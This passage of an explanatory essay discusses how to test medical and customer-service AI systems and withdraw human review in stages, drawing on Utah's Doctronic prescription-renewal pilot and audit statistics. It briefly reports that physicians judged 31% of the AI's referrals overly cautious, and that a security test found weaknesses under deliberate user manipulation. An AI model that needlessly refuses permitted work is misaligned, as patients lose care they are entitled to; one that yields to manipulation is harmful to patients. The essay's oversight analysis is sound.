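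Sometimes the test covers a different task. Doctronic's proposal, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations to support automatic renewals. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and the study recorded no clinical hallucinations. Even for urgent care, finding none in 500 cases shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.6%. The study is also weak evidence about renewals, where the main danger may be a slow change in a patient who feels well.

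Testers may not use a system as the public does. They tend to describe a case fully, whereas members of the public in the Oxford medical study often left out details the model needed. Some users will also lie to get what they want. According to the Office's page on the Utah pilot, an outside security test found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, although the Office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Before dropping human review, an evaluator should watch ordinary users with real problems, including some who have a reason to mislead the model.

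### Withdrawing review in stages

Even a good test covers only the past, so it is safer to withdraw review gradually. The appliance maker could go through four stages, moving to the next only when the results meet a limit that it set in advance:

1. Employees check every answer before it goes out, and the company records what would have happened without them.
2. The model's answers go out at once, and employees check all of them soon afterwards. This is suitable only where a late correction can still prevent the harm.
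3. Employees check the least confident answers before they go out and a random sample of the others afterwards.
4. The random sample gets smaller, but never stops.

The sample has to be random because customers complain only about errors they notice. A customer who is wrongly told that a repair isn't covered may pay for it without complaining.

The company also needs a rule for restoring full review. Suppose employees audit 1,000 random answers a month and the acceptable error rate is 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the audit will find 17 or more errors in about 3% of months, so restoring full review at 17 errors would cause few false alarms. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the first month's audit after the change would find at least 17 errors nearly four times out of five. An audit of 100 answers a month would take much longer to detect the change, because the average count would rise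 only from one error to two.

Published cases of an organisation reducing review after a test like this are hard to find, but Utah's pilot has a suitable plan for doing so in stages. Under the draft agreement, physicians check prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Nonalgorithmic reports that these numbers apply to each group of medicines separately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) adds that the system must show "consistent safety" in each phase before the next begins, and that random checks continue in the third. The draft agreement has physicians review every case in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%.

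The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, so its published results come from a system that physicians were checking. Nonalgorithmic gives later figures that Doctronic reported to the state and that the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Two physicians disagreed with the system on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. If those 13 are among the requests the AI completed, the rate of disagreement is above 2%. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

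The first phase also has too few cases to detect rare harm reliably. If 0.5% of renewals were dangerous, a review of 250 patients with one renewal each would find no dangerous ones about 29% of the time. Finding none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases would put an upper bound of about 0.24% on the rate, which may be low enough for an allergy spray but not for a heart drug.

A test result applies only to the system and conditions that the evaluator tested. Several kinds of change should therefore trigger a new test:

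- The developer changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the confidence cut-off.
- The sources change, for example because someone adds a new collection of documents or stops updating an old one.
- The service takes on new kinds of user, question or product.
- The facts change, as when a new law or a safety recall makes old answers wrong.
- The reviewers change, or have to check more answers in the same time.
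- An audit exceeds its limit, or turns up a kind of error more serious than any in the test.

Some of these changes may be coming in Utah. Physicians thought that 31% of the system's referrals to them were overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The earlier agreement rate may not apply to the renewals approved after such a change, because the system would previously have referred them to physicians as too doubtful. The company also hopes to add medicines, possibly including injectable ones. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford wrote that once an organisation has adopted an AI system, the vendor may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original version received. One safeguard would be to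 return to full review after any such change and repeat the stages, at least for the cases it affects.
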